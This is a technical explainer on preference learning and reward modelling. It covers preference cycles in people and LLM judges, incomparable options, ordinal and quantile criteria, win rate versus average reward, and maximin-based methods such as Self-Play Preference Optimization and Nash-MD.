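When the consistencies are positive, the stronger player is always the favourite, so the strengths give a transitive order. Higher consistency makes the result more predictable. This model fits the margins of 2, 2 and 1 exactly, with strengths of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 and consistencies of 1, 4 and 1. The margin between a and c is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The model is a special case of the two-number embeddings in the General Preference Model, which can also represent cycles.

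When 20% of the win rates in games between computer programs were hidden, the more general two-number model predicted them better than Elo did on average. In an analysis of 4.7 million online chess games, the model produced a fully transitive order among pairs of players who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft II, a strategy game with a reputation for cycles, looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs with over 200 games.

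These are small groups of strong players who met often, so the results may not hold for everyone. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites earlier work that found violations of transitivity in human chess and among Go programs.

### How common cycles are

The best-known evidence on individual people is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky offered people pairs drawn from five gambles, which ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4. Some people chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, which had nearly the same chance of winning. But they chose the likelier prize when comparing the first gamble with the last, where the difference in chances was obvious, so their preferences formed a cycle.

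Zhang and colleagues cite this study as a reason to model cyclic preferences, but it does not show that cycles are common. Tversky selected eight of 18 volunteers for the main experiment because a preliminary test suggested they would show cyclic preferences. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity in only one of the eight.

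Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that even a real violation of transitivity need not mean that anyone holds a cyclic preference. A person might have a transitive order at every moment but change it between trials. Their combined choices could then form a cycle, as pooled votes do in Condorcet's paradox. This explanation fitted most of the data the researchers examined.

Developers often use language models to compare responses. These judges are easier to test because they can compare every pair. A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

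*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tests two older LLM judges on assessing how well responses follow instructions. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) uses four models to compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) covers long answers to questions, and *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tests JEV, a model for comparing texts, on 80 responses.

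| Judge | Cyclic triples | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| Four models, judging coherence | 0.8–4.1% | Gupta and Kumar |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| JEV | 0.8% | *JEV versus LLMs* |

The tasks differ, so the table can't rank the judges, but GPT-3.5-Turbo was hardly more consistent than a coin.

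Many articles can have at least one cycle even when the average share of cyclic triples is low. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so a single cycle is 1.8% of them. Gupta and Kumar found at least one cycle in 33% to 67% of the articles, depending on the judge and the criterion. In the worst case, Mistral Small's judgements of one article contained 17 cycles.

Many of these cycles appear to come from options of nearly equal quality. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when all three responses came from similarly good models. It produced none when Xu and colleagues averaged its preferences over all the instructions and compared whole models. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that ties account for 85–90% of judges' transitivity violations. For example, a judge might call a and b equal, and b and c equal, but still prefer a to c.

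Position bias also contributes, and it too is worst for close pairs. JEV can declare a tie as well as choose a text, so the option it chooses can have a probability below 50%. In those cases, swapping the order of the texts changed the winner 37% of the time. When the probability was above 95%, swapping never changed the winner.

Gupta and Kumar also tried reversing the smallest number of comparisons that would remove every cycle. This brought the ranking closer to human ratings for one judge, moved it further away for another, and made no difference for the remaining two. The cycles here look mostly like noise, but removing them would be a mistake if they reflected real preferences.

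The judge JEV was more consistent in the direction of its preferences than in their size. It satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, which rules out cycles, in 98.4% of the triples tested, but strong stochastic transitivity in only 80.2%. No model based on score differences can match the win rates in the remaining fifth, though some of the violations may be small.

**Measuring a judge's consistency.** If a judge has compared every pair without ties, we can quickly count the cycles from each item's number of wins. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with w wins beats both other items in w(w − 1)/2 triples. Summing this over all items gives the number of transitive triples, and the rest are cyclic. The *coefficient of consistency* is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cycles to the largest number possible. For 80 items the maximum is 21,320, so JEV's 639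 cycles give a coefficient of 0.97.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends this measure and describes it as a summary of the cyclic part of the Hodge decomposition. The summary is imperfect, because the table with margins of 2, 2 and 1 gets a perfect coefficient of 1 even though a third of the sum of its squared margins is cyclic.

They also warn that consistency within one run doesn't make a ranking reliable. A judge that shuffled the items at random before each run and answered every comparison according to that order would never produce a cycle, but its ranking would change at random from run to run. Pokharel and colleagues had three language models prioritise homeless households for housing and patients for emergency care. The Llama model had the fewest cycles, but the Qwen model's rankings were the most stable between runs.

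**Pooled annotators.** Cycles can be common in pooled data even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses, and each is equally likely to hold any of the six possible orders. Of the 216 combinations, 12 (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. As the number of annotators grows, the probability of a cycle approaches 8.8%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that this probability never falls below a fixed positive number for five or more annotators.

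The probability of a cycle rises quickly with the number of responses. If 90 responses are split into 30 separate triples, each triple has an 8.8% chance of a cycle under the same assumption, so the chance of at least one cycle among them is about 94%. These figures show that cycles can arise even when every annotator is rational. They do not estimate how common cycles are in actual datasets, because real annotators agree far more than the assumption implies, especially when one response is clearly better.

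### Does a more detailed representation help?

Most reward models turn a response into an embedding, then use a small final layer to turn the embedding into a score. Responses with the same embedding get the same score. A more detailed embedding can distinguish more responses, but Dong and colleagues show that it can also expose more preference cycles.

They split the *excess loss*, the amount by which a reward model's loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor of win rates, into two parts:

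- The *embedding loss* comes from treating different responses as the same.
- The *agreement cost* comes from forcing the remaining preferences into a single score.

The three routes illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose the embedding records only whether a route is indoors, so the corridor and the lift look the same. The lift beats the courtyard 2/3 of the time, and the corridor beats it 1/3 of the time. On average, an indoor route beats an outdoor one half the time. Equal scores predict this perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero. But the embedding hides the real win rates, which adds a loss of 0.057 per comparison of two different routes.

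Now suppose the embedding distinguishes all three routes. The embedding loss falls to zero, but the embedded preferences now contain the cycle. Equal scores are still the best fit, so the agreement cost is 0.057. The total error is unchanged, but it now comes entirely from the agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues tested this on three datasets of human preferences: Jester (joke ratings), Sushi (rankings of sushi types) and MT-Bench (judgements of chatbot conversations). On all three, embeddings with more dimensions had a lower embedding loss but a higher agreement cost. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and they conclude that the most detailed embedding can be worse than a simpler one.

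Cycles alone can't explain that last result. If a detailed embedding keeps all the distinctions of a simpler one, a reward model using it can copy the simpler model's scores exactly, so its lowest possible loss on the same comparisons can't be higher. A minimum at an intermediate size has to come from something else, such as incomplete training or limits on the allowed scores. In the tests of Direct Preference Optimization, for example, Dong and colleagues averaged an existing policy's scores within each group of responses instead of training new ones.

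The split is still informative. If most of the excess loss is agreement cost, a larger network that outputs a single score will not remove it. Dong and colleagues prove that this cost is at least a positive constant times a weighted average of the squared sums of log-odds around triangles. A comparison model avoids this cost, but an agent that uses one still needs a rule for choosing within a cycle.

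### Options that cannot be compared

A single score also can't represent incomplete preferences. If one route is faster and another is safer, the manager may be unwilling to call either better or to call them equal. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets labellers choose from four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Developers usually discard pairs that a labeller can't decide, as though the labeller had made an error. Drago and colleagues instead follow the economist Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 that a rational person may be unwilling to rank two options, even as equal.

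Incomparability differs from indifference. If someone is indifferent between two routes, making one slightly faster should make them prefer it. If they can't compare the routes because one is much faster and the other much safer, a small gain in speed may still not give them a preference. Equal scores can't represent this difference, and neither can the comparison models described so far, because a margin of 0 or a win rate of 50% could mean indifference or incomparability.

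The proposed solution gives each option several scores, one for each criterion. One option is better than another if it is at least as good on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. Two options are incomparable if each is better than the other on some criterion.

People don't answer perfectly consistently, so Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model to give each of the four answers a probability. With two criteria, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's lead on each. The model first calculates a strength for each answer:

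- First is better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- Second is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- Equal: α
- Incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

It then raises e to the power of each strength and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The numbers α and β set how readily the labeller answers "equal" or "incomparable", and γ sets how much a conflict between criteria counts.

If α = 0.5 and β = 0, setting γ = 1/√2 makes "incomparable" stronger than both "better" answers exactly when the two leads have opposite signs.

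| Leads (speed, safety) | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 3 | 88% | 0.2% | 7% | 4% |
| 0, 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| 3, −3 | 4% | 4% | 7% | 85% |

A Bradley-Terry model that added up the two criteria would predict 50% in both of the last two rows.

This model is harder to train. The Bradley-Terry loss is *convex* in the score difference, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere and has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the desired behaviour has a convex loss when there are two or more criteria. Leads of (3, −3) and (−3, 3) should both make "incomparable" likely, so the loss for that answer should be low at both points. The loss should be higher at their midpoint, (0, 0), where "equal" should be more likely. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at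 both ends.

The developers also have to know how many criteria there are. Drago and colleagues' earlier paper shows that enough scores per option can represent any incomplete but transitive preference on a finite set. The smallest sufficient number is the *order dimension*. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. But the order dimension never exceeds the size of the largest group of options in which no two are comparable, which gives a practical upper limit.

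Using a separate score for each criterion still can't represent cycles. If a is at least as good as b on every criterion, and b is at least as good as c on every criterion, then a is at least as good as c on every criterion, so the preference is always transitive. Representing both cycles and incomparability would require a comparison model with a separate output for "incomparable".

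## Can an order without magnitudes handle chance and long tasks?

Even a complete, transitive order of outcomes can leave an agent unable to choose. Suppose the delivery robot hands its parcels to couriers, and a parcel can arrive within the hour (A), arrive the next day (B) or get lost (C). Everybody prefers A to B and B to C. A reliable courier always delivers the next day. A reckless one delivers within the hour half the time and loses the parcel the other half.

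The order doesn't determine which courier is better. If A, B and C are worth 1, 0.4 and 0, the reckless courier is better, because it is worth 0.5 on average and the reliable one is worth 0.4. Raising B's value to 0.6 makes the reliable courier better, though the order stays the same.

The same problem arises when outcomes are added up over time. Suppose the robot has two parcels and can get either A then C, or B both times. A then C is better under the first set of numbers (1 against 0.8), but B both times is better under the second (1.2 against 1).

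An order is *ordinal* information and leaves out the relative sizes of the gaps, which are *cardinal* information. Ordering actions by long-run value avoids the problems with chance and long tasks, but only because whoever produced the order has already weighted the outcomes by their probability and added up the value over the steps.

### What the order does settle

Some choices require only the order of the outcomes. If two couriers either deliver within the hour or lose the parcel, the one who delivers 60% of the time is better than the one who delivers 50% of the time, however much better delivery is than loss. One option *stochastically dominates* another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to produce that outcome or a better one. But dominance leaves many options unranked. The reckless courier is more likely to achieve A, and the reliable one is more likely to achieve B or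 better, so neither dominates.

*Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) uses such orderings to rank a robot's policies when some pairs of outcomes can't be compared. It considers three versions of the ordering, which can differ in this case but agree when every pair can be compared.

The order is also enough if there are only two levels of reward and the task never ends early, because the agent needs only to get the better one as often as possible. With three levels, the middle value matters. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) gives an example with a discount of ½. In one state, the agent can take a small reward and stay there, or take a large reward and, half the time, land in a second state where it earns nothing for one step. Taking the large reward is best if the large, small and zero rewards are 2, 1 and 0 (a discounted total of 3.2 against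 2), but taking the small one is best if they are 10, 9 and 0 (18 against 16).

### Measuring utility with gambles

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get magnitudes from comparisons alone. The comparisons have to be between *gambles*, which give each outcome some probability. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, list four conditions on a person's preferences. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to gambles. The other two are:

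- **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. If the office manager prefers next-day delivery to a lost parcel, this remains true when a coin flip first decides whether the choice will matter.
- **Continuity.** If X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u whose average ranks all gambles in the same order as the preferences do.

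The break-even mixture in the continuity condition measures utility. Suppose u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, and the manager is indifferent between certain next-day delivery (B) and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. The gamble has an average utility of 0.6, so u(B) = 0.6. The manager never has to state a number. Each comparison between B and a new gamble can halve the range in which the break-even probability lies, so ten comparisons can narrow that range to a width of about 0.001. Without gambles, the manager's choices would show only that B ranks between A and C.

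The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. With u(A) = 100 and u(C) = 20, the same answers give u(B) = 68. The theorem therefore fixes utilities only up to a change of scale and shift, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. On every such scale, B is 60% of the way from C to A.

We can also use gambles to compare two gaps directly. Bowling and colleagues show that A beats B by the same amount as C beats D exactly when an even gamble between A and D is as good as an even gamble between B and C. This follows from rearranging u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D) into ½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C).

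Most preference data don't contain comparisons of this kind, because labellers usually see runs whose random outcomes are already settled. Pitis (2019) points out in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that a labeller judging a run that narrowly avoided a dangerous area has to guess what the agent would have done there. The theorem also assigns a utility to each whole run, and splitting that utility into per-step rewards requires a further condition.

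### Planning with preferences instead of numbers

*Dynamic programming* solves a task backwards. It finds the best last decision in each state, then the best second-to-last decision given those, and so on. In 1974, Mitten's *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* proposed replacing the numbers in this procedure with preferences. A computer could present the alternatives at each stage, and a person would choose the best ones.

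Mitten's method replaces magnitudes with an assumption called *monotonicity*. If one way of finishing the task is better than another, it must remain better after the same earlier steps are added to both. The computer can then permanently discard the worse one. The person comparing them still has to weigh the risks and later consequences, since they are partial plans rather than immediate outcomes.

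Monotonicity can easily fail. Suppose a courier wants the best chance of finishing a two-part journey within ten minutes. For the second part, one road always takes six minutes, and another takes three or eight minutes with equal probability. The steady road is sure to be fast enough if the first part took three minutes, but only the variable road has a chance if it took five. No single ranking of the two roads is right in both cases, so the state has to include the time already used, which makes the problem larger.

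Published applications have had this problem. *Analysis of a Preference Order Assembly Line Problem* shows that a method for dividing work along an assembly line generally violates monotonicity, so its solutions may not be optimal. The method does give optimal solutions for one class of problems, but an ordinary dynamic program can replace it there. *Analysis of a Preference Order Traveling Salesman Problem* finds a similar flaw in a route-planning method, which remains useful as a rule of thumb. *Multicriteria Finite Dynamic Programming*, a doctoral thesis, describes the conditions that guarantee monotonicity as fairly restrictive in practice.

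In 1975, Sobel extended the approach to endless tasks. Pitis builds on two assumptions similar to Sobel's. *Dynamic consistency* requires an agent to rank plans for what follows an action the same way before and after taking it. *Countable transitivity* roughly means that an endless chain of improvements leads to something better than its starting point.

Dynamic consistency and countable transitivity together allow policy improvement to work without numbers. Suppose that, in every state, following a new rule for one step and then returning to the old policy is better than following the old policy throughout. By dynamic consistency, following the new rule for two steps is at least as good as following it for one, three steps are at least as good as two, and so on. Countable transitivity then implies that following the new rule forever is better than following the old policy.

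The preferences must cover whole policies, including their risks, and an order of immediate outcomes can't supply those preferences. Henig (1994) also notes that neither Mitten nor Sobel checked whether the preferences they assumed imply that a value function exists.

Preferences over gambles don't always imply a scalar reward. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) starts from a single order over probability distributions of whole runs. It proves that, for tasks of limited length, a best policy exists if the order is complete, transitive and *consistent*. Consistency is a weaker form of independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one may create a tie but can't reverse the preference.

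One example applies a lexicographic preference to average scores. The manager wants the fewest crashes on average and considers speed only when two policies have equal crash rates. No mixture of a fast, safe run and a crash is then as good as a slow, safe run, because even a tiny chance of a crash makes the mixture worse. Continuity therefore fails, and no utility function represents the preferences over all gambles, but backward planning still finds the best policy.

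Completeness and transitivity aren't enough without consistency. In another example, taking an action counts as good if a particular first event is certain to have happened, and as bad otherwise. The best plan before the task begins is never to take the action, but once the event has happened it is to take the action as often as possible, so no policy is best at both times.

### Choosing a reference

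Weng's method starts with an order of immediate rewards and counts how often each occurs during a run, usually giving later ones less weight. It assumes that preferences over these counts are complete and transitive, that adding the same outcome to both runs doesn't change which is better, and that enough repetitions of any advantage can outweigh any disadvantage. Weng proves that such preferences always rank runs by a sum of numerical rewards, although the assumptions don't determine what those numbers are.

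The numbers come from a *reference point*, which is a collection of outcomes. Each outcome's score is the share of the collection that it matches or beats. Suppose the office uses its last ten parcels, of which two arrived within the hour, five arrived the next day and three got lost. Next-day delivery matches or beats eight of the ten, so it scores 80%. Delivery within the hour scores 100%, and a lost parcel scores 30%. The reliable courier therefore scores 80%, and the reckless one averages 65%. But if five of the ten had arrived within the hour and two the next day, the reliable courier would score only 50%, and the reckless one would still average 65%.

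Each outcome's frequency in the reference therefore replaces its numerical worth. The best policy is easy to interpret because it maximises the chance that one of its outcomes, drawn at random, matches or beats one drawn from the reference. The reference could be a past run, an acceptable route or the policy of a skilled player. But Weng acknowledges in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* that this moves the difficulty from choosing numbers to choosing a reference. Evenly spaced rewards, such as 1, 2 and 3, implicitly use a reference in which every outcome is equally common.

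### Choosing a quantile

A *quantile* criterion fixes a probability instead of a reference. The most familiar example is the median, the middle outcome when a policy's outcomes are ranked from worst to best, so comparing policies by their medians requires only an order. In *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert and Weng (2016) extend Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values, to optimise quantiles. They note that companies often use quantiles when they want nearly all customers to get good service, not just the average customer.

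Here the chosen percentage replaces magnitudes. If the reckless courier delivers within the hour 51% of the time, the median outcome is A, which the user prefers to certain next-day delivery. At 49%, the median is C, which the user ranks below next-day delivery. At exactly 50%, the lower median is C and the upper median is A, so the user has to choose which median to use. A more cautious user could look at the outcome 5% of the way up from the worst, and would then prefer the reckless courier only if its chance of success were above 95%.

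The criterion depends only on the outcome at the chosen quantile. A 51% chance of delivery within the hour has the same median as a 100% chance. This makes quantiles insensitive to arbitrary values for extreme outcomes, but it also means that the median does not reflect a 49% chance of disaster.

Quantiles also violate independence, so a plan that is best at the start may not look best later. In an example from Weng's second paper, adapted to parcels, the robot is at a depot with two couriers:

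| Courier | Within the hour | Next day | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Y | 0% | 62% | 38% |

X has the better median. Now suppose that the robot has only a 50% chance of reaching this depot, and will otherwise use one where 40% of parcels arrive the next day and 60% get lost. If it plans to use X, 54% of parcels will be lost overall, so the median parcel is lost. If it plans to use Y, 49% will be lost, so the median parcel arrives the next day. The robot should therefore plan to use Y, but on reaching the depot it would prefer X. Gilbert and Weng have the agent keep to its original plan. Weng proves that, for a given starting state, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal for the quantile, but a different starting state may require a different policy.

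### Winning more often and winning by more

Training on comparisons often amounts to maximising a *win rate*, which can conflict with maximising the average reward. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, compares a sure reward of 0 with a risky action that earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The risky action wins 90% of the time, but its average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, so a learner maximising the average would choose the sure 0. Yu proves that a learner using only the results of such comparisons moves towards the risky action.

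Numerical rewards don't always prevent this mistake. GRPO, a popular method for training language models, tries a group of actions and divides their rewards by the spread within the group. This enlarges the small gains in groups without a loss and shrinks the −20 in groups with one. GRPO ended up choosing the risky action in all 20 of Yu's runs. Only a version that didn't rescale the rewards chose the sure 0.

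Averaging Bradley-Terry probabilities has the same flaw, as the earlier example of the even and uneven policies showed. Here, if the risky action pays off, its outcome has a σ(1) = 73% chance of being preferred to 0, and if it fails, almost no chance. The average is about 66%, so an agent that maximises the average of σ(r − r') still takes the risk, while one that maximises the average of r − r' does not.

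The remedy is again to fit σ(M) to comparisons between individual outcomes, which makes the margin M equal the log-odds. If Bradley-Terry holds, M is 1 for the good outcome and −20 for the bad one, and the average is the correct −1.1. The agent has to take the log-odds before averaging, because the log-odds of the overall 66% are about +0.65, which would again favour the risk. Margins can also be averaged over the steps of a long task, as Colaço Carr and colleagues do.

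Learning large margins directly takes a lot of data. Under Bradley-Terry, an outcome worth −20 would be preferred to one worth 0 only about once in 485 million comparisons. In any realistic dataset, outcomes worth −20 and −15 would both lose to 0 every time, so these comparisons could not distinguish them. Intermediate outcomes make the task easier. If they are spaced 2 apart, the better one in each neighbouring pair wins 88% of the time, and ten such gaps add up to 20. But adding the gaps is valid only if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds.

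Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, defend the win rate as the basis for evaluating models. They argue that an evaluation should rise with P, the probability that a response is preferred, and should weight each pair of responses by how often it occurs. They prove that any such evaluation is an average of h(P) for some increasing function h.

The ordinary win rate uses P itself. If h is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, the result is the average reward minus a constant. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the ordinary win rate to the average reward. How much a lopsided comparison counts depends on h, which the preference data don't determine.

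Zhang and Ranganath also prove that every choice of h leads to the same best model if Bradley-Terry holds. This is consistent with Yu's example because a language model chooses its response directly, whereas Yu's agent chooses an action and chance determines the outcome. The language model can therefore always give the highest-scoring response, which has the best chance of being preferred to any alternative. The choice of h can also matter for language models if training penalises them for moving too far from the original model, because they may then be unable to give the best response every time.

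Winning more often may be the better goal when the magnitudes are arbitrary. If the designers had no particular reason to write −20, they might have written −5, and the risky action would then have averaged +0.4. Its win rate is 90% in both cases. But ignoring magnitudes is also a strong assumption, because it treats a late parcel and a destroyed robot as equally serious defeats. Yu warns that comparisons alone give too little weight to rare, large losses.

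Weng (2011) gives another argument for winning more often, which applies even when the numbers are meaningful. A high average matters most when a policy will run many times, but a user who will run it only once or a few times may care more about the chance of doing better than the alternative. In Yu's example, taking the risk once gives a 90% chance of coming out ahead. After seven attempts, the chance of being ahead in total is only 48%, because a single loss outweighs all the gains. A learner that compares single attempts would therefore favour the risk, while one that compares totals over seven attempts would slightly favour the sure 0.

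Win rates can also produce cycles when everybody agrees on the order of the outcomes. Weng adapts an earlier example with five outcomes, ranked from best (1st) to worst (5th):

| Policy | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0% | 51% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Y | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Z | 49% | 0% | 0% | 51% | 0% |

X beats Y 51% of the time and Y beats Z 51% of the time, but Z beats X 74% of the time. Weng avoids this cycle by comparing every policy with the same reference.

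## How should an agent choose when preferences form a cycle?

In a cycle, every option loses to another, so an agent can't choose one that beats all the rest. Weng compares each option with a fixed reference, but the choice depends on which reference is used. Other rules use only the comparisons between the available options, and they can select different options.

Suppose the office pools its employees' comparisons of the robot's three routes. The corridor (a) beats the lift (b) 60% of the time, the lift beats the courtyard (c) 70% of the time, and the courtyard beats the corridor 80% of the time. If every 10 percentage points above half count as a margin of 1, then

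M(a,b) = 1, M(b,c) = 2 and M(c,a) = 3.

### Condorcet, Borda and maximin

A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other. It is the obvious choice if it exists, but here each route loses to one of the others. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) drew random subsets from 136 programs that rank search results, and compared the programs using simulated clicks. The chance that a subset contained a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as subset size increased.

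The *Borda* rule picks the option with the best average result against all the options.

| Route | Against corridor | Against lift | Against courtyard | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 0 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Lift | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Courtyard | 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The lift and the courtyard tie for first place, and the corridor comes last.

The *maximin* rule lets the agent choose at random and looks for the probabilities with the best worst-case result. Here the robot should take the corridor with probability 1/3, the lift with probability 1/2 and the courtyard with probability 1/6. The average margin of this mixture against each route is

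- corridor: 1/2 × (−1) + 1/6 × 3 = 0
- lift: 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × (−2) = 0
- courtyard: 1/3 × (−3) + 1/2 × 2 = 0.

No route beats the mixture, so no other mixture of the routes can either. In any cycle of three, each option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives shares of 2:3:1 here.

The maximin mixture uses the corridor twice as often as the courtyard, although the corridor has the worst total. The Borda rule counts every opponent equally, so the corridor's heavy defeat by the courtyard lowers its total. The maximin rule scores a mixture by its worst result against any opponent. If the robot split its trips evenly between the Borda rule's two winners, always taking the lift would beat that split by 1 on average. Only the corridor beats the lift, so the maximin mixture has to include the corridor.

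### A fitted score follows the Borda rule

Developers who fit a Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons are implicitly using the Borda rule. Fitting matches predicted wins to actual wins, and an option with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent. If labellers compare all pairs equally often, the option with the highest score therefore has the most actual wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that this holds even when training penalises large scores.

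For the three routes, the fitted model scores the lift and the courtyard equally, 0.41 above the corridor. It predicts that the lift beats the corridor 60% of the time, but the corridor actually beats the lift 60% of the time. The lift and the courtyard are tied for an agent that maximises this score, so a few extra labels could make it always take one or the other.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) say in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward models in effect choose the *Copeland winner*, the option that wins the most pairwise contests. But their formula adds up margins, which is the Borda rule. Counting wins would leave all three routes tied with one each.

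The Borda rule can also fail to choose a Condorcet winner. Dudík and colleagues note that a Condorcet winner, if there is one, is always the only maximin solution, so the maximin rule would always choose A in the earlier example, where action A beat both B and C but the fitted model ranked B first.

### From utility theory to machine learning

The maximin rule treats the choice as a game between two players who each name a route. The first player receives the margin of their route over the other player's, and the second player loses the same amount. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, in such a game, the most one player can guarantee by randomising equals the least the other can limit them to. Antisymmetry makes the players interchangeable, so neither can have an advantage, and this amount must be 0. Every table of margins therefore has a mixture that no option beats. When both players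 use it, neither can gain by switching, so their choices form a *Nash equilibrium*.

In the 1980s, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a theory of utility that allows cycles, called *skew-symmetric bilinear utility*. Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, apply it to agents. To compare two gambles p and q, one averages the margin between their outcomes, written φ(x,y):

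φ(p,q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x,y).

If φ(x,y) = u(x) − u(y), this is ordinary expected utility. Other choices of φ can break both transitivity and independence.

Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the theory with three dice. Die A shows 4 on five sides and 1 on the sixth, die B shows 3 on five sides and 6 on the sixth, and die C shows 2 on three sides and 5 on the other three. If φ measures the difference between two rolls, the dice are equally good, because each averages 3.5. If φ records only which die rolled higher, A beats B 25 times in 36, while B beats C and C beats A 21 times in 36 each. The maximin mixture is then 3/13 for A, 3/13 for B and 7/13 for C. C gets the largest share because A's margin over B is the largest of the three.

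Fishburn also studied the mixture as a voting rule in 1984, though Swamy and colleagues trace the rule to 1965. Dudík and colleagues introduced it to learning from comparisons under the name *von Neumann winner*. They suggested running two copies of a learning program against each other, each trying to win the comparisons.

Developers who treat margins as payoffs can use the methods that train programs to play two-player games. An agent can improve by competing against itself, with a comparison model scoring the results.

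### Training one policy against itself

Training two competing networks is often unstable and takes twice the memory. Swamy and colleagues proved that one is enough. If both players start with the same policy and use the same update, antisymmetry gives them the same feedback, so their policies never differ. Their method, *Self-Play Preference Optimization* (SPO), works as follows:

1. Sample several responses from the current policy.
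2. Compare every pair of them.
3. Give each response a reward equal to its win rate against the others.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeat.

A response's reward depends on what else the policy currently produces. Suppose the robot starts by taking each route equally often. The corridor has the worst average margin, so its share falls. With the corridor rare, the lift gains on the courtyard because the lift is preferred of the two. Once the lift is common, the corridor starts to gain, and once the corridor is common, the courtyard does. The policy can keep circling like this without settling.

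SPO's guarantee therefore applies to the average of all the policies during training. The bound on this average's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T updates, so halving it takes four times as many updates. If one option clearly beats all the others, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

In the first experiment, SPO spent 50 million steps choosing among three options with cyclic preferences. Its choices, averaged over training, almost exactly matched the maximin mixture for a range of margins. The baseline trained the same kind of policy on a reward model, which it kept updating with new comparisons, and typically ended up choosing a single option.

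The second experiment used a simulated four-legged robot. The comparisons depended on where the robot finished, and each direction lost to the one 45 degrees ahead of it. This rule treats all directions alike, so a maximin policy should use them equally. During training, the robot's final position kept moving around a circle. Its use of the directions was roughly equal on average, but at any one time it favoured one of them.

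Swamy and colleagues also tested SPO on preferences without a cycle. When a hidden numerical reward determined the comparisons, SPO generally learned at least as quickly as the reward-model method. SPO used 1 million comparisons and the other method used 2.5 million, although the researchers had not tried to minimise either number. When they reversed some of the labels at random, SPO did about as well as the reward-model method on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages many comparisons, which removes some of the noise. All the labels in these experiments came from programs, so the results don't show how well SPO works with human judgements.

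### Making the last policy the right one

Averaging thousands of policies is impractical for language models because the developer would have to store them all. The final policy has to be good by itself. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) achieves this with a method called Nash-MD.

Nash-MD penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the language model before this training, which gives the game exactly one equilibrium. At each update, the current policy plays against a blend of itself and the reference policy. Munos and colleagues prove that after T updates, the distance between the latest policy and the equilibrium is at most proportional to 1/T. But the penalty pulls this equilibrium towards the reference policy, so another policy may beat it in the original game.

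The researchers tested a simplified version on summarising online posts. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to compare summaries, using 92,820 human judgements. Its agreement with human judgements on test data peaked at about 78%, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. They then trained several policies from the same starting model for 10,000 steps each. To compare two policies, they had PaLM 2, a much larger language model, judge 2,000 pairs of summaries.

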